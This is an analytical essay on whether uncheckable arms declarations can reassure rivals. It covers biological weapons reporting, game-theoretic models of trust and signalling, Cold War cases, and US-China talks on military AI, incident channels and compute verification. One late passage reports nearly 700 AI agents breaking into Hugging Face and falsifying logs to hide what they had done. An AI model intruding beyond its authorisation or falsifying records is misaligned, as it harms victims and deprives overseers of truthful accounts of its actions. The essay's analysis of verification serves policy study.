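Fewer than half of the Biological Weapons Convention's members submitted reports in any year before 2021. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also lists concerns that the reports may be incomplete or inaccurate, that they receive too little analysis, and that access to many of them is restricted. The United Nations' *BWC Confidence Building Measures* portal gives access to a report only if the state that wrote it agrees.

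Participation has since improved. By September 2025, the Implementation Support Unit had received 108 reports that year, and the record for a full year was 113. The final total for 2025 was 122, or 65 per cent of members, according to *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, an article by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank that takes Russia's side. The article counts 100 reports in 2026, a third of them public, though the total may rise because some states miss the April deadline. About 72 per cent of the 2026 reports include data on research centres and laboratories, and 36 per cent include information on past offensive or defensive programmes.

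These figures measure participation, which can rise without making the reports more credible. As with defence white papers, a violator can report as regularly as an honest state. According to the State Department, China has reported every year since 1989 but has never disclosed the offensive programme that the United States assesses it ran until at least the late 1980s. North Korea reported once, in 1990, that it had nothing relevant to declare.

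Even who has reported can be disputed. According to the State Department's report, Iran has made only two submissions since 2011, in 2016 and 2021. The Implementation Support Unit lists Iran among the states that reported in at least three of the previous five years. The Unit is the UN office that collects the reports, so its list is probably the better evidence. If the State Department is wrong about this, that is a reason to read the rest of its report with some care, although its other claims concern very different things.

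### Where the dispute stands

Russia denies the American charges. In 2021 its foreign ministry dismissed that year's compliance report for its "lack of any conclusive evidence", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. American critics have sometimes made a similar complaint. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* found that the 2020 edition offered little evidence, though it was commenting on the whole report, not the biological section.

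In 2022 Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate American military biological activities in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The Russian International Affairs Council also cites a 2006 report by the Arms Control Association, an American group, which found that the United States had left classified projects out of its returns, including one in which researchers rebuilt and tested a Soviet biological bomb. Such omissions don't prove that a weapons programme exists, but they give Russia a reason to discount American returns, just as Soviet history gives the United States a reason to discount Russian ones.

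Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated for years over a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Since 2023, a working group has been trying to agree on new measures, including some on verification. Progress depends on consensus, but the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members could not agree even on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and closed the three-day meeting on its first day.

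The group's August 2026 session went better. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, describes provisional agreement on the text about confidence-building measures and on most of what future talks about verification should cover. Delegates still disagreed about whether any new arrangements could be legally binding, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

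## Why an accurate declaration may still fail to reassure

A rival may believe a declaration completely and still decide to arm. It can learn about the other state's forces from the declared figure without coming to trust that state enough to make restraint the better choice.

Suppose a rival thinks its neighbour is 60 per cent likely to be peaceful. The neighbour declares 1,000 tanks, and the rival's satellites confirm the number. If 80 per cent of peaceful states in the neighbour's position would keep about 1,000 tanks, and 70 per cent of aggressive ones would too, the rival's estimate rises only to 63 per cent. The rival now knows the size of the force but has learned almost nothing about what the force is for. If only 40 per cent of aggressive states would keep so few tanks, the same number would raise the estimate to 75 per cent.

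A state that declares a large arsenal may want only security. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that can build weapons every year and attack at any time. When one wants only security and the other wants territory, the first ends up with more weapons on average. It builds to deter an attack, while the greedy state has no reason to pay for a large army it won't be able to use.

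### How much trust is enough

The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as a probability in a 2000 article and a 2005 book. In his model, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe it in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, a state's trust is its estimate of the chance that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

In a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs from the earlier one, a state that wants only security gets 4 if both sides show restraint, 3 if it arms alone, 2 if both arm and 0 if only its rival arms. If *p* is the probability that its rival shows restraint, the state gets 4*p* on average from restraint and 2 + *p* from arming, so restraint is better only if the state is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will show restraint too. In general the threshold is *L*/(*L* + *G*), where *L* is what the state loses by showing restraint if its rival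 arms (here 2) and *G* is what it gains by showing restraint if its rival does too (here 1).

The table shows the effect of three declarations on such a state.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from arming | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 2.40 | 2.60 | Arms, as it would have anyway |
| 64% | 68% | 2.72 | 2.68 | Restrains instead of arming |
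| 70% | 95% | 3.80 | 2.95 | Restrains, as it would have anyway |

Only the smallest of these changes in belief affects what the state does. Switching gains the state only 0.04, but it raises the payoff of a neighbour that has already shown restraint from 0 to 4, if the neighbour has the same payoffs. A state that has barely crossed the threshold can easily cross back after one ambiguous satellite photograph.

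The threshold is this sharp because the state has only two choices. A government deciding how many tanks to buy can adjust the number in response to small changes in its confidence. Decisions such as whether to start a missile programme are closer to all or nothing.

### How large a gesture must be

Kydd's remedy for low trust is a costly gesture, and his model shows how costly it should be. In each of two rounds, two states choose simultaneously between restraint and arming, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, so an α of 0.5 makes the first round half as important as the second.

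Suppose peaceful states have the payoffs above, and aggressive states have the same payoffs except that they get 4 from arming alone and 3 from mutual restraint. Each side thinks the other is only one-third likely to be peaceful, so neither would show restraint if they met just once. The table gives a state's average total payoff over both rounds, depending on whether it makes the gesture of restraint in the first. Each state expects peaceful rivals to make the gesture and aggressive ones to refuse, and trusts only those that make it.

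| Importance of the first round (α) | Peaceful state: makes the gesture | Peaceful state: refuses | Aggressive state: makes the gesture | Aggressive state: refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **2.93** | 2.47 | **2.87** | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | **3.33** | 3.17 | 3.17 | **3.33** |
| 1.0 | 4.00 | **4.33** | 3.67 | **4.67** |

If the first round matters little, an aggressive state also makes the gesture so that it can exploit its rival's trust in the second, but if the two rounds matter equally, even a peaceful state finds the gesture too risky. When states see a one-third chance that their rival is peaceful, the gesture reveals which states are peaceful only if α, the importance of the first round relative to the second, is between 0.40 and 0.67.

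Kydd proved that a suitable range exists however little the two sides trust each other. This answers the "offensive realists", who hold that states must assume the worst of one another and object that any gesture safe enough to make carries too little risk to prove anything. But with these payoffs the range narrows sharply as trust falls. If each side thinks the other is only 10 per cent likely to be peaceful, the first round must be worth between 10.5 and 11.8 per cent of the second, and no government could measure the importance of a troop withdrawal that precisely.

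Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University. The experimenters gave each player peaceful or aggressive payoffs and told each the chance that the other was peaceful. As the theory predicts, gestures were more informative when more was at stake. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the gestures when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much. Peaceful pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

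Participants cooperated much less than Kydd's model predicts. When trust started at one-third, 60 to 80 per cent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with intermediate stakes. So the offensive realists may be wrong about what rational states would do but partly right about how people behave.

### Gorbachev's cut of 500,000 troops

On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without waiting for the West to reciprocate. The Los Angeles Times reported that this would reduce the Soviet army by more than 10 per cent and that six tank divisions would leave Eastern Europe. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw units that specialised in assault river crossings, which an army needs much more for invasion than for defence.

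Kydd counts the speech among several gestures that an expansionist leader would not have made. Gorbachev had already signed a treaty abolishing medium-range missiles and begun to leave Afghanistan, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

The Soviet troop cut was large enough to make an attack on Western Europe harder, but small enough for the Soviet Union to risk. It kept millions of troops and its nuclear weapons, which left NATO with a good deal to worry about. According to the Los Angeles Times, the United States and Britain welcomed the Soviet moves but wanted to see more, while West Germany favoured a warmer response. The American and British governments also feared that the moves were eroding support in West Germany for new short-range nuclear weapons. The governments may have reacted differently because they began with different degrees of trust, or because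 some thought they had more to lose by being wrong.

Observers still disagree about what persuaded the West. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline did much to push the Soviet Union into retreat. If it could no longer afford the troops, even an aggressive leader might have cut them, so the cut was weaker evidence of Gorbachev's intentions than Kydd suggests. The cut still left the Soviet Union less able to attack, whatever his motives. Other accounts emphasise domestic political reform, which a leader planning only to deceive the West would have had little reason to risk.

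All these changes happened within about three years, so their effects are hard to separate. The timing suggests that the troop cut was not enough to reassure Washington. George Bush's administration spent the first months of 1989 reviewing its policy, and some of its senior members suspected that Gorbachev was trying to divide NATO. Their doubts eased mainly after the Soviet Union allowed its allies' governments to collapse that autumn.

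The Warsaw Pact's declaration of January 1989 came between these events. The declared total could not have shown that Gorbachev was peaceful, but it gave the West a starting point for measuring the cuts, since the withdrawal of six divisions means little to a rival that does not know roughly how many remain.

### When the truth alarms or tempts a rival

An accurate figure can make a rival less willing to restrain itself even if its opinion of the other state's intentions stays the same. Suppose the state with the two-thirds threshold learns that its neighbour has far more missiles than it thought. Being caught unarmed would now be much worse, so the payoff for it falls from 0 to −2 and the threshold rises from 67 to 80 per cent. If the state is 70 per cent confident of its neighbour's restraint, it would have shown restraint before it heard the figure but will now arm.

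A broadly accurate declaration may have backfired in October 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, made public how far ahead of the Soviet Union the United States was in nuclear weapons. He meant to deter Moscow. Some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness was one reason Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year, though he also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

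A true figure can also reveal weakness. In the simplest version of Fearon's 2011 model, a state attacks if it has at least *m* times as many weapons as its rival. If *m* is 1.5, a state with four units of weapons is safe from a rival with five, because the rival would need six. But the rival could build a sixth unit before the weaker state responded, and an honest declaration of four units would show it that one more was enough.

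Both states in this model know exactly how many weapons the other has and what the other wants, yet they still arm. Two equally matched states build until neither could win by adding one more unit before the other responds. If an attacker needs 1.5 times as many weapons to win (*m* = 1.5), they build three units each. If it needs only a 20 per cent advantage, they build six each, and if it needs three times as many weapons, they build one each. Accurate declarations would not shorten this race, because neither side would learn anything new from them. If the build-up would cost too much, the two states fight at the start instead.

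Governments worry about revealing weakness. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) found that between the world wars Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms limit would have required, because it feared they would expose gaps in its forces. An unverified total would have exposed less, but a government with something to hide may not want to publish even that.

### Today's strength and tomorrow's intentions

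The most serious limit on a true figure is that it covers only the present. In his 1995 article, Fearon argued that war can result not only from private information but also from states' inability to commit themselves to a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) developed the idea and showed that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything relevant.

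Suppose two equally strong states dispute an income of $100 a year for ten years. A war would cost each side $20 and give the winner all the remaining income. Fighting now would give each state $500 − $20 = $480 on average, so both would rather share the income equally and get $500. But one state is growing, and by next year it will have a 90 per cent chance of winning.

Next year the rising state could expect 0.9 × 900 − 20 = $790 from a war, so it would no longer settle for $450. The declining state could expect only $70 from fighting and would have to accept a settlement of about that much. Even if it received the whole $100 this year, it would end up with about $170, so it would do better to attack now. The rising state would be willing to promise to keep sharing equally, but nothing could hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

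Both governments know every number in this example, so an honest declaration of the rising state's present strength cannot prevent the war. A slower change in relative strength might prevent it. If the rising state's chance of winning next year were only 55 per cent, the declining state could expect $385 from fighting then. With $100 this year, it would have $485, slightly more than war now would give it.

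Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a hostile rising state will often cooperate until it has grown strong, because showing its aims early would provoke others into stopping its rise. He gives the example of China in the early 2000s. It mostly worked within the existing international order, but American observers knew that a China with hostile aims would have had good reason to do the same. Because both types of China would have behaved alike, observers could not have used an accurate declaration of its forces at the time to tell which type they faced.

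### Why it is easier to show resolve than goodwill

Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is usually harder than convincing it that one is willing to fight. If a rising state is willing to fight over an island today, it will probably be even more willing when it is stronger, so its threats remain informative as its power grows. Its gestures of goodwill may not remain informative, since it makes them when it has little choice.

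An honest state also usually gives up more to show goodwill than to show resolve. A leader who would fight loses nothing by committing himself to it, and the weapons he buys to back up the threat will help him if war comes. A peaceful state that disbands divisions is more exposed to every other neighbour. Suppose it would gain 2 units of security by winning the trust of its western neighbour but lose 2.5 against its eastern one. It will keep the divisions, and the western neighbour cannot distinguish it from a state that keeps them in order to attack.

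Buying only defensive weapons avoids this problem when such weapons are cheap and easy to recognise. Yoder points out that many aggressive states would then buy them too, so a rival learns little from the purchase.

A rival may also misjudge which dispute a state's behaviour is about. Yoder lists four possible reasons for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. The United States would have little to fear from a China that cared only about resources or identity, but much more from one that wanted to control shipping. A hostile state gains by giving the harmless reason, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it claimed that it wanted only to unite ethnic Germans. In open bargaining, by contrast, a state gets the best terms by admitting which issues matter most to it.

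An accurate aggregate declaration, such as a total of 300 warships, may still fail to reassure other states because it doesn't show which sea or which neighbour the ships are meant for.

Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible. He suggests, among other things, that a declining power could adopt limited containment whatever the rising state does. A hostile state would then gain less by pretending to be friendly, because it would meet some opposition anyway. Yoder's argument rests on the kinds of signal that scholars have described, and he accepts that only evidence could show how often each kind occurs. But the argument fits the finding in some surveys that voters punish broken promises of restraint less than broken threats, or not at all.

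### When openness helps an attacker

Inspections could make a declaration more believable, but Coe and Vaynman argue that they also create a danger, and so a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who can confirm that a base has no banned missiles can also learn where the base keeps its fuel and how well its guards are trained. A state therefore needs to be open enough for its rival to trust an agreement, but not so open that the rival would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces.

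Suppose state B has agreed not to arm and state A wants to check. B will cheat unless A has at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it, but A's satellites and spies would catch only 30 per cent of attempts. Each side would have an even chance of winning a war now. A will break the agreement and attack if its chance of winning rises above 65 per cent.

| What A learns from inspections | A's chance of winning when it can catch 60% of cheating | Highest detection rate that is safe for B | Agreement possible? |
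|---|---|---|---|
| Each 10 points of detection add 3 points to A's chance of winning | 59% | 80% | Yes |
| Each 10 points of detection add 6 points to A's chance of winning | 68% | 55% | No |

In the second case, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, although both would be better off without an arms race. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections gave A no military advantage, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could let A inspect everything. Fear of cheating therefore cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare.

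Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three sets of cases, which together involve almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991, even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weak, but Britain would not accept them for itself. The great powers limited only the building of large warships, which their spies could count without inspections. Most American and Soviet agreements also covered weapons that each side could watch on its own, and the two accepted inspections only when they thought these would expose little else.

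These cases show that governments took the trade-off seriously, but not how often it was the deciding obstacle, since a government that never wanted an agreement could also object to the risk of spying.

Coe and Vaynman warn that voluntary reports can let a rival infer things the state did not disclose. This can happen even with an aggregate declaration, which includes no locations. Suppose a rival has located 95 missiles and has no idea how many others exist, so attacking them would be risky. If the state honestly declares 100, the rival knows that it has failed to locate only five, and an attack looks much safer. A series of annual totals can also reveal how fast a state's factories work, and a comparison between categories can expose a shortage, for example of lorries to carry its tanks.

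Totals usually reveal less than inspections do, but they also do little to expose cheating. In the example above, B's published total might help A notice a few more discrepancies and raise its chance of catching B from 30 to 35 per cent, still far below the 60 per cent it needs. A total can raise that chance enough only where a rival's own intelligence is already almost good enough, as with large warships. Where intelligence is poor, a state can publish a total fairly safely, but its rival will still want inspectors.

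### When information calms a dispute and when it inflames one

Researchers who study past crises disagree about whether more information makes peace more likely. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord (1999) examined seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the border dispute between China and the Soviet Union in 1969. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, neither side wanted war in any of the seven, but four ended in war. Openness often made matters worse, though its effect was unclear in the case of the First World War. In one crisis, secrecy seemed to help the two sides reduce tensions.

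In 1967 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israel's politics through the press. Newspapers gave most space to the more belligerent Israeli leaders, but also reported that Israelis were divided over how to respond. Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis, which ended in a war that Finel and Lord think neither side wanted. In 1898 British and French newspapers inflamed a dispute over the Upper Nile by printing unauthorised and hostile statements, but officials kept talking in secret, and France gave way.

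This evidence is a limited guide to declarations. Finel and Lord looked only at crises, so they would have missed any dispute that openness had settled before it became a crisis. They also studied free presses and public debate, which produce a confusing mass of statements, whereas a published total is a single statement and gives a rival less to choose from. The Federation of American Scientists, reviewing Lord's later book on the subject, called the harm from too much transparency "still a rather hypothetical problem", given how much governments continue to keep secret.

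Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* (2006 manuscript, published 2007) found that the effects of transparency vary. He studied four UN peacekeeping missions and five crises handled by the Concert of Europe, the system of great-power meetings that began in 1814. He found that the Concert's meetings often increased transparency a little, but that this rarely calmed anyone and mostly helped governments threaten each other effectively.

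In the winter of 1814 Russia supported Prussia's claim to Saxony, and there was talk of war. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance against Russia and Prussia, and the British foreign secretary told the Tsar about it the next day. Russia then made Prussia back down. The information was accurate and prevented a war, but it did so by showing the Russians and Prussians that they faced stronger opposition than they had thought. In some other crises, better information only made clear that the governments disagreed, and at times it raised the risk of war.

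Information had a more calming effect in Cambodia, where the UN organised elections after the civil war. Some voters had heard that pencils in the polling stations contained radio beacons that would reveal how they voted. UN broadcasts explained that the ballot was secret, and 90 per cent of voters took part. These fears were false and the UN was not a party to the conflict, whereas a government that declares its own tanks is an interested party and its neighbour's fears may be justified.

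Lindley also found cases where information made little difference. On the Golan Heights, UN observers could add little because Israel and Syria already knew much about each other. In Cyprus, the two sides could repair fortifications near the buffer zone but not strengthen them, so each tended to assume the worst when the other did building work there. The UN could report what the soldiers were building, but it could not always persuade the other side that the purpose was innocent.

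## Whether declarations that cannot be checked can reassure states racing on AI

UN observers in Cyprus could watch soldiers repair a wall even when they could not prove what it was for. A government worried about a rival's AI programme often cannot watch even the work, because much of it happens inside computers and the result fits on a hard disk. The stakes may also be higher. Some analysts believe that the first state to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way in every kind of dispute indefinitely.

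A sceptic can argue that unchecked declarations are useless in these circumstances. Patell and Guest quote a short version by Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who wrote in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Applied to declarations, the argument runs as follows:

1. An insincere state can publish any reassuring declaration as cheaply as a sincere one.
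2. A rival could not detect a hidden AI programme.
3. The first state to build very powerful AI would gain so much that neither penalties nor the loss of its reputation would deter it from lying.
4. So no declaration about AI that a rival cannot check should change what the rival does.

The ease of copying a declaration does not by itself prove that it cannot reassure a rival, because cheap talk can carry information when sincere and insincere states want different reactions. The other two premises remove two more reasons for honesty, the fear of exposure and the wish to be believed later. A declaration for which all three premises hold should leave a rival unmoved, but the premises hold much better for some declarations about AI than for others.

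### No totals for military AI

No government seems to have published a total for its military AI. The closest to one may be an inventory that the Pentagon compiled in 2021. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the inventory listed 685 AI projects and left out classified ones. A rival could learn little from that number, since a project might be software for sorting invoices or for picking targets. The UN Register of Conventional Arms covers armed drones but doesn't distinguish those that choose their own targets from those that a pilot steers.

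Declarations of military AI lack totals partly because models are hard to count. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte if each weight fills one byte, so an army can copy it onto a thousand machines in a day. A declared total of 12 military models would therefore not show how many machines ran them. Engineers can also retrain one general model for many purposes, and two honest ministries could count the results differently, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact did with tanks in 1989.

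Governments could more easily define totals for advanced chips, electricity or staff. A rival would learn from these totals roughly how much computing a state could do, but not what it was computing.

Companies publish far more than governments about what their AI can do, and foreign armies read it. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company's announcement can therefore work like a national declaration that its government neither wrote nor checked.

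### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments' declarations about military AI have mostly been about how they intend to use it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their published accounts of the meeting.

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and seem to have reached a broader understanding. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

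The 2026 understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but neither government has put it in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no statement released after the talks included it. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi asked both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but it doesn't report him mentioning military limits. If the Chinese army later broke the understanding that Bessent described, nobody could point to a Chinese text that it had violated.

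What counts as human involvement is also unclear. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the operation as a whole. A commander who approves 500 targets in ten minutes spends an average of 1.2 seconds on each, but could still claim to have taken part in every decision. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

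Both promises are nearly impossible to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether the officer inside may overrule a computer program. An insincere government could make either promise without giving anything up, so the sceptic's point about copying applies to both.

The nuclear promise is nevertheless easy to believe, because national leaders have their own reasons to keep the power to launch. But a rival that understands this was already confident, so it learns almost nothing from the promise. The promise may still help in other ways, for example by giving officers in both countries an agreed principle to cite when a contractor offers them a faster system.

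Armies have more reason to break the broader promise, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A rival that could believe this promise would learn much more from it than from the nuclear one, but rivals have less reason to believe it.

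### Warnings about accidents

Talk is more likely to work when both governments fear the same event. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

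The American and Chinese governments published nearly identical texts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the main difference is that the Chinese version has "AI" where the American one has "super intelligence". The White House had announced that the leaders agreed to use the new term. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording, according to *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The disagreement is harmless, but it shows that two governments can describe the same conversation differently.

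The September announcement gave no opening date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share, according to the Greek report InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

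A warning through such a channel is cheap talk, but it can still be believable if it comes early enough. Suppose an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, has broken into a rival's power grid. The agent's owner knows whether this was an accident or an attack, and the rival has not noticed the break-in yet.

| What happened | Owner warns the rival | Owner says nothing |
|---|---|---|
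| Accident | −2 (embarrassment) | −5 (the rival finds out and may retaliate) |
| Deliberate attack | 0 (the rival stops the attack) | 6 (the attack succeeds) |

A state whose system intrudes on a rival by accident is better off warning the rival, while a state that intrudes as an attack is better off keeping quiet. The rival can therefore believe an early warning, even though an attacker could send the same one just as easily. Once the rival has discovered the intrusion, an attacker no longer gains from silence and will also call it an accident, so the statement no longer helps the rival tell an accident from an attack.

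The channel would thus work best if governments learned of accidents before the victims did. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both countries would first need rules obliging AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Reporting may be difficult even for a cooperative company, which may hear about an intrusion from the victim if its agents hide their tracks. VOA describes a case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

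A state may also keep quiet about a real accident. If a warning would reveal that its agents can break into well-defended networks, sending it might bring a loss of 6 instead of 2, and the state would lose less by staying silent. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A rival should therefore not take silence on the channel as proof that nothing has gone wrong, or a late confession as proof of an attack.

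Overlapping fears also give each side some reason to share safety tests honestly, since a bad accident in one country could harm the other. Advice to be careful is harder to trust than a report of an accident, because a state that is behind gains if the leader slows down. Al Bayan reports that Trump drew this conclusion in September, telling journalists that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead. He may have been wrong about China's motives, but a message he expected China to send in any case could not change his mind. A state's reports of its own systems' failures are more believable than warnings about its rival's, because they embarrass the sender and may help the rival avoid the same mistake.

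These exchanges did not slow the competition in 2026. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure that could help both governments understand the risks. The sceptical argument does not rule out this modest benefit, because it is about whether rivals can trust each other to hold back.

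### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

The sceptic is partly right that nobody could detect a hidden programme, but it depends on the programme's size. Training the largest models takes a great deal of electricity. If each advanced chip, with its cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts. Satellites can photograph its buildings, substations and cooling plant while they are under construction. A site with 5,000 chips needs 7.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use, so a government could hide it inside one.

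*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check rules on large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Under the proposed scheme, a state first declares its large uses of computing. Other states must then check that the declared models are what the state claims and have the required properties, and establish that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

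Outside estimates can help reveal hidden data centres, but they are rough. Suppose a state declares a million advanced chips and its rival can estimate the true number to within 10 per cent. The state could hide another 100,000 chips within that margin of error, enough for twenty secret groups of 5,000, each large enough to concern Baker and colleagues.

How much these hidden groups matter depends on how much computing a dangerous model requires. If only the largest sites can produce one, a rival can learn a lot by watching those sites. But training methods are also improving. If they became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years, and the rival's estimates would have to become far more accurate to remain useful.

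Chip sales offer another source of evidence. Buyer and seller both have records, as with the arms transfers in the UN Register, so a buyer that reports too few chips risks being contradicted by the seller. The United States licenses the sale of some American chips to China, which should help it estimate China's legal supply. But Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own industry. American restrictions may therefore reduce what the United States knows about China's supply, since it can count its own exports more easily than chips made in China.

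The computing itself is the hardest part for outsiders to observe. A photograph of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are training a translation service or a system for finding weaknesses in power grids, and an important improvement in training methods might be small enough to send in an email. Photographs also cannot show that a state has no secret models, so its declaration that it has none is as hard to prove as Iraq's declaration that it had no undeclared weapons.

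Insiders can also expose a hidden programme, as Vladimir Pasechnik did when he defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme. If each person who knows the secret has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent with 1,000 people and about 10 per cent with 100. AI systems already help to develop their successors, so a future secret programme may need fewer people and be less likely to be exposed by a defector.

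Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat and they were fully independent, the three that rely on people would together have a 66 per cent chance, and all six would have 88 per cent. A 66 per cent chance of being caught would deter a state that gains as much from a successful lie as it loses when caught. If the state gained ten times as much as it risked, deterring it would take a chance of about 91 per cent, slightly more than all six provide.

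The three technical methods do not yet work well enough. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round them until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued in a 2025 report that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often make up for the missing technology. But an inspector might also be able to steal a model or learn how to attack the site. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in older kinds of arms control. Baker and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into methods that would confirm a declaration without exposing the models, data or code.

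The case for insisting on verification first is strongest for limits on large training runs, because a secret violation could matter a great deal and a state that showed restraint alone might fall behind without making anyone safer. It is a weaker reason to ignore declarations until verification exists, since there is already some risk that national intelligence agencies or whistleblowers will expose a lie.

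### When the prize outweighs the penalty

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince a rival that it would not "trample" it, their term for using an AI advantage to threaten a rival's survival. They describe two obstacles. The power shift problem is that a state's conduct and the consequences it faces today may be weak evidence of what it would do after gaining enormous power. The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

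The power shift problem increases what a state can gain by lying and weakens the punishment if it is caught. Suppose a state gains 1 from an ordinary lie and loses 2 if caught. Its rival can keep it honest with a 33 per cent chance of detection. If the lie concerns a programme that would give the state a decisive advantage, it might gain 10 and lose perhaps 0.5 if caught, because its rivals could do little to punish it afterwards. The rival would then need a 95 per cent chance of detection.

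A hidden programme may fail, however, which weakens the sceptic's claim about the prize. If it has a one in ten chance of producing the advantage worth 10, its average value is 1. If the rival would also expose it before it succeeded, while the state still depended on other countries, the penalty is again 2 and the threshold returns to 33 per cent. Patell and Guest themselves doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, since the leading state would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation to an acceptable level. The sceptic can reply that governments act on their beliefs, and an excited government may put its chances at nine in ten.

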